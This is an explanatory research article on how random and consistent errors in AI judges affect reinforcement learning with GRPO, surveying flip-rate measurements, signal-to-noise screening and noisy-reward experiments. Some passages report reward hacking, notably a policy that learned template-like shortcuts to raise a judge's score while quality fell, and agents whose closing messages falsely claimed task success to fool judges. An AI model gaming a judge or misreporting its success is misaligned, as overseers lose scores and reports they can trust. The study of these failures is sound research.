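# Random noise in AI judges used as rewards: does it protect reinforcement learning or harm it?

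## How an AI judge's verdict trains a model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains one language model, called the policy, using scores from another, called the judge. The policy writes an answer, the judge scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use RLAIF mostly for tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice, summaries and creative writing.

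An AI judge may give the same answer an 8 on one call and a 6 on the next. This variation, known as judge noise, becomes part of the reward, and researchers disagree about its effect on training. That effect depends largely on how the training algorithm uses scores to update the policy.

### From written principles to live grading

The name RLAIF comes from *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harmful outputs. The standard method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, used tens of thousands of human comparisons between pairs of responses. Bai and colleagues kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model for the harmlessness comparisons. They gave it two responses and a principle from a short written list, and asked which response fitted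 the principle better. They then trained a separate preference model on the answers and used its scores as the reward. A preference model computes a number without writing any text, so it gives the same response the same score every time. Any noise in the AI comparisons stayed in the preference model's training data.

The direct method in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) removes the preference model, which learns from responses the policy wrote early on and goes stale as the policy changes. Instead, a language model rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge puts 50% on a 7, 30% on an 8 and 20% on a 6, the reward is 7.1 before rescaling, whereas sampling a single rating would give 6, 7 or 8 by chance.

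Many current judges write down their verdicts, often with reasons. For mathematics or code, a program can often grade the answer by comparing it with a key or running tests. For tasks that are hard to verify, the Chinese company DeepSeek uses a judge with written criteria, and the model being trained also serves as that judge, according to the company's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

A list of such criteria is a rubric. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), the reward is typically a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts on each criterion. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, the judge receives the question, the response and a numbered list of criteria, and marks each criterion true or false with a one-sentence reason. Suppose a rubric has four criteria with weights 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the judge finds that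 a response meets all but the last. The score is 8 out of 10, or 0.8. If a second call to the judge on the same response also marks one of the criteria with weight 3 as unmet, the score drops to 0.5.

That can happen because the judge produces its verdicts the way it produces any other text, by drawing each word from a probability distribution. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) treats both the verdicts and the reasons as random draws in its notation.

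### One training step

For example, a prompt might ask the policy to explain to a patient why antibiotics do not cure a cold. The policy writes several responses, called a group. In this example there are four, and the judge scores them 9, 7, 7 and 1 out of 10.

The algorithm that most of the work on noisy judges assumes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train an extra network, about as large as the policy, to predict how good a response ought to be. GRPO does without it and compares each response with the rest of its group. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

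$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage determines how strongly the update makes a response more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative). In the example, subtracting the mean of 6 leaves 3, 1, 1 and −5. Dividing these by the standard deviation of 3, the typical distance from the mean, gives the advantages in the table. The last two columns show what happens if the judge scores the same four responses again and gives B a 5.

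| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Score on a second call | Advantage on a second call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +3 | +1.00 | 9 | +1.18 |
| B | 7 | +1 | +0.33 | 5 | −0.17 |
| C | 7 | +1 | +0.33 | 7 | +0.51 |
| D | 1 | −5 | −1.67 | 1 | −1.52 |

The responses are the same, but the update now makes B less likely instead of more likely. The noise in B's score also changes the other three advantages, because the group's mean and standard deviation include that score.

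The policy update comes next. For each response the algorithm works out which small change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ would make that response more likely, multiplies the change by the advantage, and averages over the group. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the core of the step as

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

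where $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\eta$ the learning rate. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A good paragraph in a bad response therefore goes down with the rest of it. GRPO also clips the update, which limits how far one step can exploit a change in any token's probability. Then the policy, slightly altered, writes new groups for new prompts.

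If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls such groups silent. Four equally good responses should form a silent group, but a noisy judge will rarely give them the same score. After division by the standard deviation, even scores of 6.3, 6.1, 6.1 and 5.5 produce the same advantages as 9, 7, 7 and 1.

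One more term usually enters the objective. The KL penalty is a cost for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and it is zero when the two agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04 and 64 responses per question. A high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model, which limits both good and bad changes.

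### What a score is made of

Not every mistake in a score is noise. Write $s_j(y)$ for the score that a judge gives response $y$ on call number $j$. Then

$$s_j(y) = q(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $q(y)$ is the true quality of the response. The consistent error $b(y)$ is the judge's average error on this response over arbitrarily many calls. The judge noise $\varepsilon_j$ is the remaining error, which varies from call to call and averages to zero.

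Suppose a judge adds two points to any response that opens with a bulleted summary. Response P opens with one and deserves a 5, while response Q does not and deserves a 6. The judge's scores therefore average about 7 for P and 6 for Q. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, scoring each response once puts P, the worse response, ahead about 68% of the time. Scoring each response sixteen times and comparing the averages puts P ahead about 97% of the time. Averaging cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of calls, but it leaves the two-point bias unchanged.

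*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar split to analyze benchmark scores. In its model, taking more samples reduces the random part, but only using several judges reduces a judge's offset. Even several judges can't remove an error they all share, because the paper measures each offset against the panel's average and so counts a shared error as quality. Researchers can likewise only estimate the true quality in the formula above.

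Both kinds of error are easy to find in practice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in its judges' scores to the judges' own randomness. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, judges differed from each other two to four times as much as a single judge varied when rerun. At least some of those judges must have been consistently wrong, though the comparison cannot show which.

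Some consistent errors are harmless in GRPO. If a judge scores every response one point too high, the group mean also rises by one point, and subtracting the mean removes the error. Errors matter when they favor some responses in a group over others, as with the bulleted summary.

### Errors in yes-or-no verdicts

Much of the theory deals with a simpler judge that only accepts a response (reward 1) or rejects it (reward 0). Such a judge can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a bad response that it accepts, and a false negative is a good response that it rejects. Youden's J combines the two rates:

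$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

J equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that ignores the response and flips a coin has a J of 0. A judge with a negative J accepts bad responses more often than good ones.

With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1, J is 0.7. A bad response then earns 0.2 on average and a good one 0.9, so J is the gap between their average rewards, which would be 1 under a perfect judge. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, note that subtracting the group mean removes the 0.2 that every response gets regardless of quality and leaves a signal scaled by J.

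That calculation assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is good or bad, but judges with the same error rates can behave very differently. Suppose one judge accepts each bad response with a probability of 0.2, purely by chance. Another accepts a bad response exactly when it opens with a bulleted summary, as a fifth of the bad responses do at the start of training. Both start with a false positive rate of 0.2. The first judge's errors have no pattern for the policy to learn, but the policy can learn to write bulleted summaries. Once every bad response opens with one, the second judge has a false positive rate of 1, and its J has fallen from 0.7 to −0.1 if its false negative rate hasn't changed. The first judge's J is still 0.7. Gupta and Joshi make this distinction central to their survey. In the studies they cover, whether the policy can find and reproduce an error matters more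 than how often the error occurs.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Exploitation, also known as reward hacking, means earning a higher score from the judge without doing the task better. During training, the score rises while quality stagnates or falls. To detect this, researchers need an estimate of quality that the policy is not optimizing, and they usually get it from a second, stronger judge. This reference judge only grades samples of the policy's work, and the training judge alone supplies the reward.

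Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ran this comparison on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained with GRPO on medical rubrics. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was the training judge. The reference judge, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6, cost twenty times as much per token, so they used it only for periodic checks. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy's responses to a separate set of hard medical questions. At first the two scores rose together, but the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 the reference judge rated the policy worse than at step 240, even though the training judge's score had kept climbing, to 72%.

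Yang and colleagues rely on the two judges' scores moving in opposite directions rather than on the 40-point gap between them, since the gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. A fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's whole curve up or down, but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. The reference judge could still mislead them if its errors changed as the policy changed, so they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the responses had changed. Both pointed to template-like shortcuts.

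### Three views of the noise

In that run, the policy exploited the judge's consistent errors. Researchers disagree about whether random noise in the judge's verdicts helps or harms training in such cases.

There are three views of how random noise in the judge's verdicts affects training. The first is that noise only slows learning. Rad and colleagues argue that as long as J is above zero, random errors change how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. The second is that noise protects training, because a reward that keeps shifting gives the policy no stable target to exploit. Yang and colleagues apply this idea by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step. The third is that noise harms training, because random errors distort the comparisons within a group and can lower the final result as well as delay it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which flipping 10% of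 individual rewards lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

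## How often judges disagree with themselves

To measure judge noise, researchers send a judge the same input several times and count how often the result changes. Their figures range from 0.13% of verdicts to 21.2%, and both extremes come from tests with random sampling switched off. The tests used different judges, but they also used different responses and different definitions of a change.

### Where the randomness comes from

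Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a number called a logit to every candidate, and the temperature setting determines how the logits become probabilities. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the probability of verdict $i$ as

$$p_T(v=i) = \frac{\exp(a_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j/T)}$$

where $a_i$ is the verdict's logit and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the logit for "pass" is one higher than the logit for "fail". The judge then passes the response 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Lowering the temperature never changes which verdict is likeliest, only how often the judge departs from it. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit.

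The formula fits a judge that gives its verdict immediately. Many judges write out their reasons first, and the verdict then depends on every word sampled in those reasons. If the reasons from one call include a remark about a missing dosage warning and those from another don't, the logits for the final verdict will differ.

Some variation remains at temperature zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists the likely causes on commercial servers. Computers round their results, so the order in which numbers are added can slightly change the total, and a server that processes many users' requests together may not always add in the same order. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and other users' requests can affect which part. Providers also spread requests over different hardware. When two tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny numerical difference can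 decide between them, and everything the judge writes afterwards may change. Ayyagari measured the effects but did not isolate the causes. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) provide some support for these explanations, since they found no variation at temperature zero in open models that they ran locally.

The order of two responses can also affect the verdict. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), reversing the order changed GPT-6's verdict on 1.5% of pairs in one benchmark and 0.9% in another. For JEV, a judge that attaches a confidence to each verdict, the figures were 3.7% and 11.1%. Prompt wording can change the verdict too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two judges on ten questions, using two prompts with the same meaning. The majority verdict over 20 calls differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 question-judge combinations. JEV gave the same decision in all 96 identical repeats but changed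 4 of 48 decisions when the researchers paraphrased the request.

A judge's sensitivity to answer order and prompt wording adds noise only if the order or wording varies between calls. If a training run keeps both fixed, that sensitivity produces consistent error instead.

### Reruns with sampling switched on

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of computer-using agents, which operate websites and software to carry out tasks. The judge receives the agent's actions, its stated reasoning and the last few screenshots, and returns success or failure. Rerunning a judge on the same input at temperature 0.7 flipped 6 to 9% of verdicts, while overall accuracy stayed stable. Flips in opposite directions largely cancel when verdicts are averaged over a benchmark. This cancellation doesn't protect a reward, because each response's own score feeds into its update.

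*The Coin Flip Judge?* repeated each pairwise comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1, using 29 tasks and two small OpenAI models as judges. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for that task. The median task's rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight tasks with rates above 20%. The experiment also shuffled the order of the two responses, which may have caused some of these disagreements. When the judges instead scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 10, repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6.

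In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how temperature affects a judge's scores for sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. They had a model rewrite neutral answers step by step to be more or less sycophantic, which gave seven known levels, and then had a judge score such answers at three temperatures. As the temperature rose, the variance between repeated scores of the same item grew by an order of magnitude, but the rank correlation between the scores and the true levels stayed at about 0.88.

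That stability is only partly reassuring for training, because the correlation uses each item's mean score, which averages out much of the noise, and because the researchers built the items to differ. The responses in a GRPO group all come from one policy answering one prompt, so they may differ much less.

### Reruns at temperature zero

Setting a grader's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee reproducible results, though many developers assume it does. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested this assumption on an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on responses near the pass mark reached about 50%. Forcing the grader to take the most likely token every time helped, but its verdicts on one or two of the seven borderline items still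 changed between runs. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer a temperature setting, so developers who use them as graders can't apply this partial remedy.

Ayyagari's experiment is much larger. Four judges each compared the answers of ten models with a fixed baseline answer, making every comparison ten times at temperature zero. On the 500 prompts of the benchmark Arena-Hard, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons, and two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5.16%. Sonnet's rate was 9.71% on a second benchmark. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the comparisons, and on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The true rates may be higher, since the provider could have answered some repeated requests from a cache.

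*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports the highest figure. GPT-4.1, set to temperature zero, compared two models' answers to 500 prompts. When it repeated the comparisons unchanged, the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about a point. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favor of one model and 49 in favor of the other.

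### Why the figures differ

The flip rates differ partly because the papers define a flip differently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* counts the calls that go against the majority, while Ayyagari counts the pairs of runs that disagree. If 50 calls split 40 to 10, the first method gives a flip rate of 20% and the second gives 33%.

Judges disagree with themselves more often on borderline items. In Yorke's experiment, a rerun changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been exact ties in a separate run, but only about 5% of those with the widest margins. Yorke had chosen two models that score almost equally, so close calls were common. Ayyagari's ten models varied widely in strength and faced a baseline from 2023, which presumably made many comparisons easy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found a similar pattern for a small Qwen judge, whose pairwise judgments scored about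 0.13 on the paper's instability index for easy items and 0.38 for hard ones. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed either score.

A yes-or-no scale exaggerates this contrast. Suppose a judge's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the pass mark is 6. A response that averages 8 will almost never fail, so two calls agree on it more than 99.9% of the time. A response that averages 6.2 will fail 37% of the time, and two calls will disagree about it 47% of the time, even though the noise in the score is the same. The flip rate therefore depends on how many responses lie near the pass mark, and a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one set of responses will hold for another.

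Asking a judge for reasons tends to increase the noise, and so does having it score responses separately instead of side by side. Li and colleagues ran each judge ten times per question with different random seeds. In single-answer grading, the judge scores two responses separately and the higher score wins. The table shows how often consecutive runs agreed on the winner or on a tie, across 350 questions at a temperature of 1.

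| Judge | Method | Verdict only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Pairwise | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Single-answer | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Pairwise | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Single-answer | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Single-answer grading probably does worse because it combines two noisy scores, and a one-point change in either can create or break a tie. It also most resembles the grading in GRPO, where the judge typically scores each response separately and the algorithm compares the scores.

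Yorke found that reasoning had a larger effect at temperature zero. Reruns changed 17.7 to 21.2% of outcomes when GPT-4.1 reasoned first, but only 2.0 to 7.0% when it gave a bare label. Under the benchmark's standard criteria, the bare-label prompts also dropped other instructions, such as checking for errors, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Yorke suggests that having the judge reason first may also be the main reason for the gap with Ayyagari's results. That seems doubtful, because Ayyagari's main experiment also required an explanation before the verdict. More likely reasons are close calls and Yorke's practice of combining two judgments, one for each order of the responses, into every outcome.

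### Screening a judge before training

For training, the size of the noise matters less than how it compares with the differences between responses. A standard deviation of 0.6 is harmless if the scores in a group differ by five points, but serious if they differ by half a point. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) test this ratio before using a judge as a reward, as they describe in *Thomson*, a report on models that Thomson Reuters trained for legal and tax work.

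They take a fixed set of prompts with several responses each and call the same judge several times on every response. The variance of the repeated scores for a response, averaged over all responses, gives the judge noise $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$. They then draw one score at random for each response, since training also uses a single call, and compute how much these scores vary within a group. That variance, $\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}$, contains both the noise and the stable differences between responses, $\sigma^2_{\text{comp}}$. Subtracting the noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

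$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{comp}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} - 1$$

*The Coin Flip Judge?* has a judge with a noise standard deviation of 0.6. If such a judge's single-call scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.7, noise accounts for 73% of the variance and the SNR is only 0.6, even though the judge may seem to be separating good responses from bad. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, the SNR would be 1.7. A judge whose scores had nothing to do with the response would have an SNR of about zero, however widely the scores varied.

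Chen and colleagues use the test to reject judges, grading prompts and reasoning settings whose apparent distinctions are mostly noise. They found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training, although they call it an imperfect diagnostic. On open-ended professional tasks, their judge scores four to six separate criteria instead of giving one overall grade, because an overall grade requires weighing several qualities against each other, and the judge can weigh them differently on each call.

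A judge can have a high SNR and still reward the wrong things, and Chen and colleagues also check their rewards against domain experts' preferences. In the notation of the previous section, the stable part of the score is $q(y) + b(y)$, true quality plus consistent error, and the test can't separate the two. Suppose a judge adds two points for a bulleted summary, half of all responses have one, and every response is equally good. With a noise standard deviation of 0.6, the SNR is again about 1.7, although all the signal is bias, and a larger bonus would raise the SNR further.

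The result also applies only to the sampled responses. If training makes the policy's responses more alike, the signal shrinks while the noise may not, so a judge that passed the test at the start could fail it later.

### Repeatable and wrong

Running a judge repeatedly on the same input cannot reveal an error that it makes every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judges at temperature zero, with about 541,000 judgments in all. They showed each pair of responses in both orders, so a judge with no preference for a position should choose the first response about half the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs. Yet Gemini's rate of choosing the first response was 12.5 percentage points away from 50%, and Qwen's was 19.2 points away. Rerunning either judge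 with the responses in the same order would mostly reproduce the same biased verdicts.

The judges in *OSReward* show a similar problem with yes-or-no verdicts. For each of the 27 models that Sun and colleagues tested, the most common mistake was to accept a task the agent hadn't finished, often because the agent's closing message claimed success. On a set of 284 hard cases, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.5% of the failed attempts and nearly all of the successful ones. If a second run rejected equally few cases, the two runs would disagree on at most about 3% of them. Measured by how often it agrees with itself, Qwen3-VL-30B would then look more reliable than judges that catch most of the failures.

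## The view that random errors only slow learning

The case that random errors only slow learning rests mainly on Rad and colleagues' mathematical model of GRPO. In the model, the judge accepts a fixed share of bad responses and rejects a fixed share of good ones, both chosen at random.

### Why the sign of J sets the direction

Take a single prompt, and let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses to it that are bad. The judge accepts a good response with probability $1-\mathrm{FN}$ and a bad one with probability $\mathrm{FP}$, where FN and FP are its false negative and false positive rates. The average reward is therefore

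$$m = (1-u)(1-\mathrm{FN}) + u\,\mathrm{FP} = (1-\mathrm{FN}) - J\,u$$

Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{m(1-m)}$.

Good responses earn $1-\mathrm{FN}$ on average, which is $Ju$ above the mean. Bad responses earn FP, which is $J(1-u)$ below it. In a large group, the average advantages are then $Ju/\sigma$ for good responses and $-J(1-u)/\sigma$ for bad ones, and the gap between them is

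$$\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

If half the responses are bad and the judge has a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1, J is 0.7 and the gap is 1.41, compared with a gap of 2 under a perfect judge.

To turn the gap into a rate of learning, Rad and colleagues treat the policy as a choice between a good and a bad response, controlled by one parameter $z$. Raising $z$ makes the bad response more likely. A small increase in $z$ raises the log-probability of a bad response by $1-u$ per unit and lowers that of a good response by $u$ per unit. Weighting each effect by its average advantage and by how often that kind of response occurs gives the average push on $z$:

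$$u\left(-\frac{J(1-u)}{\sigma}\right)(1-u) + (1-u)\left(\frac{Ju}{\sigma}\right)(-u) = -\frac{J}{\sigma}\,u(1-u)$$

The share $u$ itself changes by $u(1-u)$ per unit of $z$, so it follows the equation

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,u^2(1-u)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides what happens:

- If J is above zero, the share of bad responses shrinks toward zero.
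- If J is zero, the share has no tendency to move either way.
- If J is below zero, the share grows until nearly every response is bad.

A judge that accepts 45% of bad answers and rejects 45% of good ones has a J of only 0.1, yet by this equation it would eventually train a policy that always answers well. This fails on prompts that the policy never answers correctly, because training then has no good response to reinforce.

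Real policies can be right or wrong in many ways. When Rad and colleagues allow for several kinds of good and bad response, the equation gains another positive factor, which doesn't change its sign. Clipping doesn't affect the main trend when the steps are small. With finite groups, $u$ fluctuates around the predicted path by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

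### How long the delay is

Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a judge whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. That estimate holds when about half the responses are bad, but their equation implies much longer delays later in training. The table gives the equation's solution for a judge that errs 25% of the time in each direction, starting from 50% bad responses. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

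| Target share of bad responses | Time with a perfect judge | Time with J = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 12.7 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 19.7 | 96 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 881 | 14 |

The slowdown comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. When a policy answers almost everything correctly, a perfect judge gives almost every response a 1, so $\sigma$ is tiny and dividing by it enlarges the penalty for the rare bad response. The noisy judge still rejects a quarter of the good responses, so its $\sigma$ never drops below 0.43 and the penalty is not enlarged in the same way. Noise can therefore slow learning a great deal for a developer who wants a very low error rate.

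### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They judged each response with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its outputs. They then flipped some of these verdicts at random, independently for each response. They used groups of eight responses and no KL penalty, and trained the model five times at each setting, for 1,410 steps each time. They measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before this training, it solved about 12.8%.

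| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Learning changes direction at the boundary the theory predicts, but the collapse at J = −0.1 is larger than expected for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that the policy began to write responses over the length limit. The software gave those responses a reward of 0, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

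The results give less support to the idea that noise leaves the final result unchanged. Every noisy run ended with lower accuracy than the clean one. Accuracy in the runs with a positive J was still rising when training stopped at 1,410 steps, which fits a delay, but it could also have been rising at that point if the noise caused a permanent loss. Rad and colleagues leave open what accuracy these runs would have reached with more training.

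The two settings with a J of 0.3 also differ, and the formula $J/\sigma$ suggests why. At the starting success rate, a judge that makes only false negatives gives nearly every response a 0, so $\sigma$ is about 0.19. For a judge that makes only false positives, $\sigma$ is about 0.44, so dividing the same J by it gives a smaller gap between good and bad responses. With eight responses per group, the difference between the settings is smaller than these numbers suggest, because the false-negative judge gives every response a 0 in many groups, and those groups provide no learning signal.

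### When errors strike a whole group

Whether errors hit responses one at a time or all together also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared four patterns of random error on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The policy wrote 16 responses to each of 374 training problems, and three unit tests checked each response. The researchers flipped test results with a probability of 10%, drawing new flips each time a problem came up. The table gives the average reward, which is roughly the share of unit tests passed, on 90 other problems at the last common checkpoint.

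| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for all 16 responses | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for all 16 responses | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors shared by the whole group lowered scores little or not at all here, while errors in individual responses lowered them by about 2 to 5 points. Many of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

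A short calculation shows why shared errors do so little damage. Flipping the whole group replaces every reward $r_i$ with $1-r_i$. The mean $m$ becomes $1-m$, so each response's distance from the mean changes sign but keeps its size, and the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage $A_i$ therefore turns into $-A_i$. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)A_i$$

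A flip rate of 20% leaves 60% of the average signal, pointing in the right direction. A silent group stays silent after a flip.

Independent flips change the average reward to $p+(1-2p)r_i$, just as group flips do, but they do more damage once GRPO normalizes the group. If 90% of the responses in a large group are correct, independent flips at a rate of 10% raise $\sigma$ from 0.30 to 0.38. The gap in advantage between good and bad responses then falls to 62% of its clean value, compared with 80% under group flips. If 97% of the responses are correct, the gap under independent flips falls to 41%.

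Independent flips also create reward differences where none should exist. Suppose all 16 responses are correct. A perfect judge gives them the same reward, so the group provides no learning signal. A judge that flips each verdict independently with 10% probability fails at least one response 81% of the time. If exactly one fails, its advantage is −3.87 and the other fifteen get +0.26. These errors cancel on average because they hit responses at random, but each one still makes a correct response less likely. Plesner and colleagues add that one cannot prove from the algebra alone which pattern gives the better policy.

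They tested group flips most thoroughly, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each flip rate. Averaged over two late checkpoints, runs with the clean reward scored 0.890. Runs with flip rates of 5 to 20% scored between 0.882 and 0.885, a loss of less than one point. Scores fell to 0.870 at 30%, 0.806 at 40%, and 0.355 at 50%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the interval at 5% includes losses of up to 4.3 points. These intervals cover only variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty for new problems is larger. In a single-run check on graduate-level science questions, accuracy peaked at 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% group flips.

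Part of the tolerance may come from a reward that the researchers never corrupted. A response without a properly marked block of code always received −0.25. Even at a flip rate of 50%, where the test results carry no information on average, the best checkpoints averaged 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training. The policy could still learn to finish its answers and mark its code, and Plesner and colleagues can't tell from the records how much of the gain came from this and how much from better programming.

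The less favorable rows of the table probably apply to AI judges. A judge that scores each response in a separate call makes its random errors separately. To produce a group flip, it would have to mistake good for bad across all 16 responses at once and then get them right the next time.

### Flipped rewards in mathematics

The most striking figures for this view come from mathematics. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and flipped the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned 1 and every right answer earned 0. With 40% of questions flipped, the policy's accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, training collapsed. For such flips J is $1-2p$, which is 0.2 at a rate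 of 40%. The average signal therefore shrank by four-fifths, but peak accuracy was less than four points lower than with clean rewards.

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they considered flipping those for individual responses too mild a test. They argue that individual flips can only weaken the reward signal and delay convergence. They report no experiment on this point, and the MBPP results suggest the opposite for GRPO. They used PPO, an older method with an extra network that predicts rewards. PPO doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, the step that makes independent errors harmful in GRPO.

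Llama-3.1-8B fared much worse. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so Rad's equation would have predicted slow improvement. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to Llama's weaker reasoning, which also held it back with clean rewards. The equation describes the average path, and a model that seldom answers correctly produces few good responses to reinforce. A run of unlucky updates could then do lasting damage, though the experiment doesn't establish that this happened.

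Qwen's robustness may also be due more to Qwen than to the nature of random noise. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before the policy's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space. If a reward that never checks an answer can produce nearly all of the gain, a small loss from flipped rewards is weak evidence about tasks where the policy must learn from the judge's verdicts.

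Two other papers support this caution but disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes it to contamination, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen MATH-500 problems before. On newly generated calculations, correct rewards improved that model substantially, while random or wrong rewards produced at most small, unstable gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that even random rewards could help both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on tasks that suited their existing abilities, but not on hard logic problems. It concludes that a model's fit with the task matters more than contamination alone.

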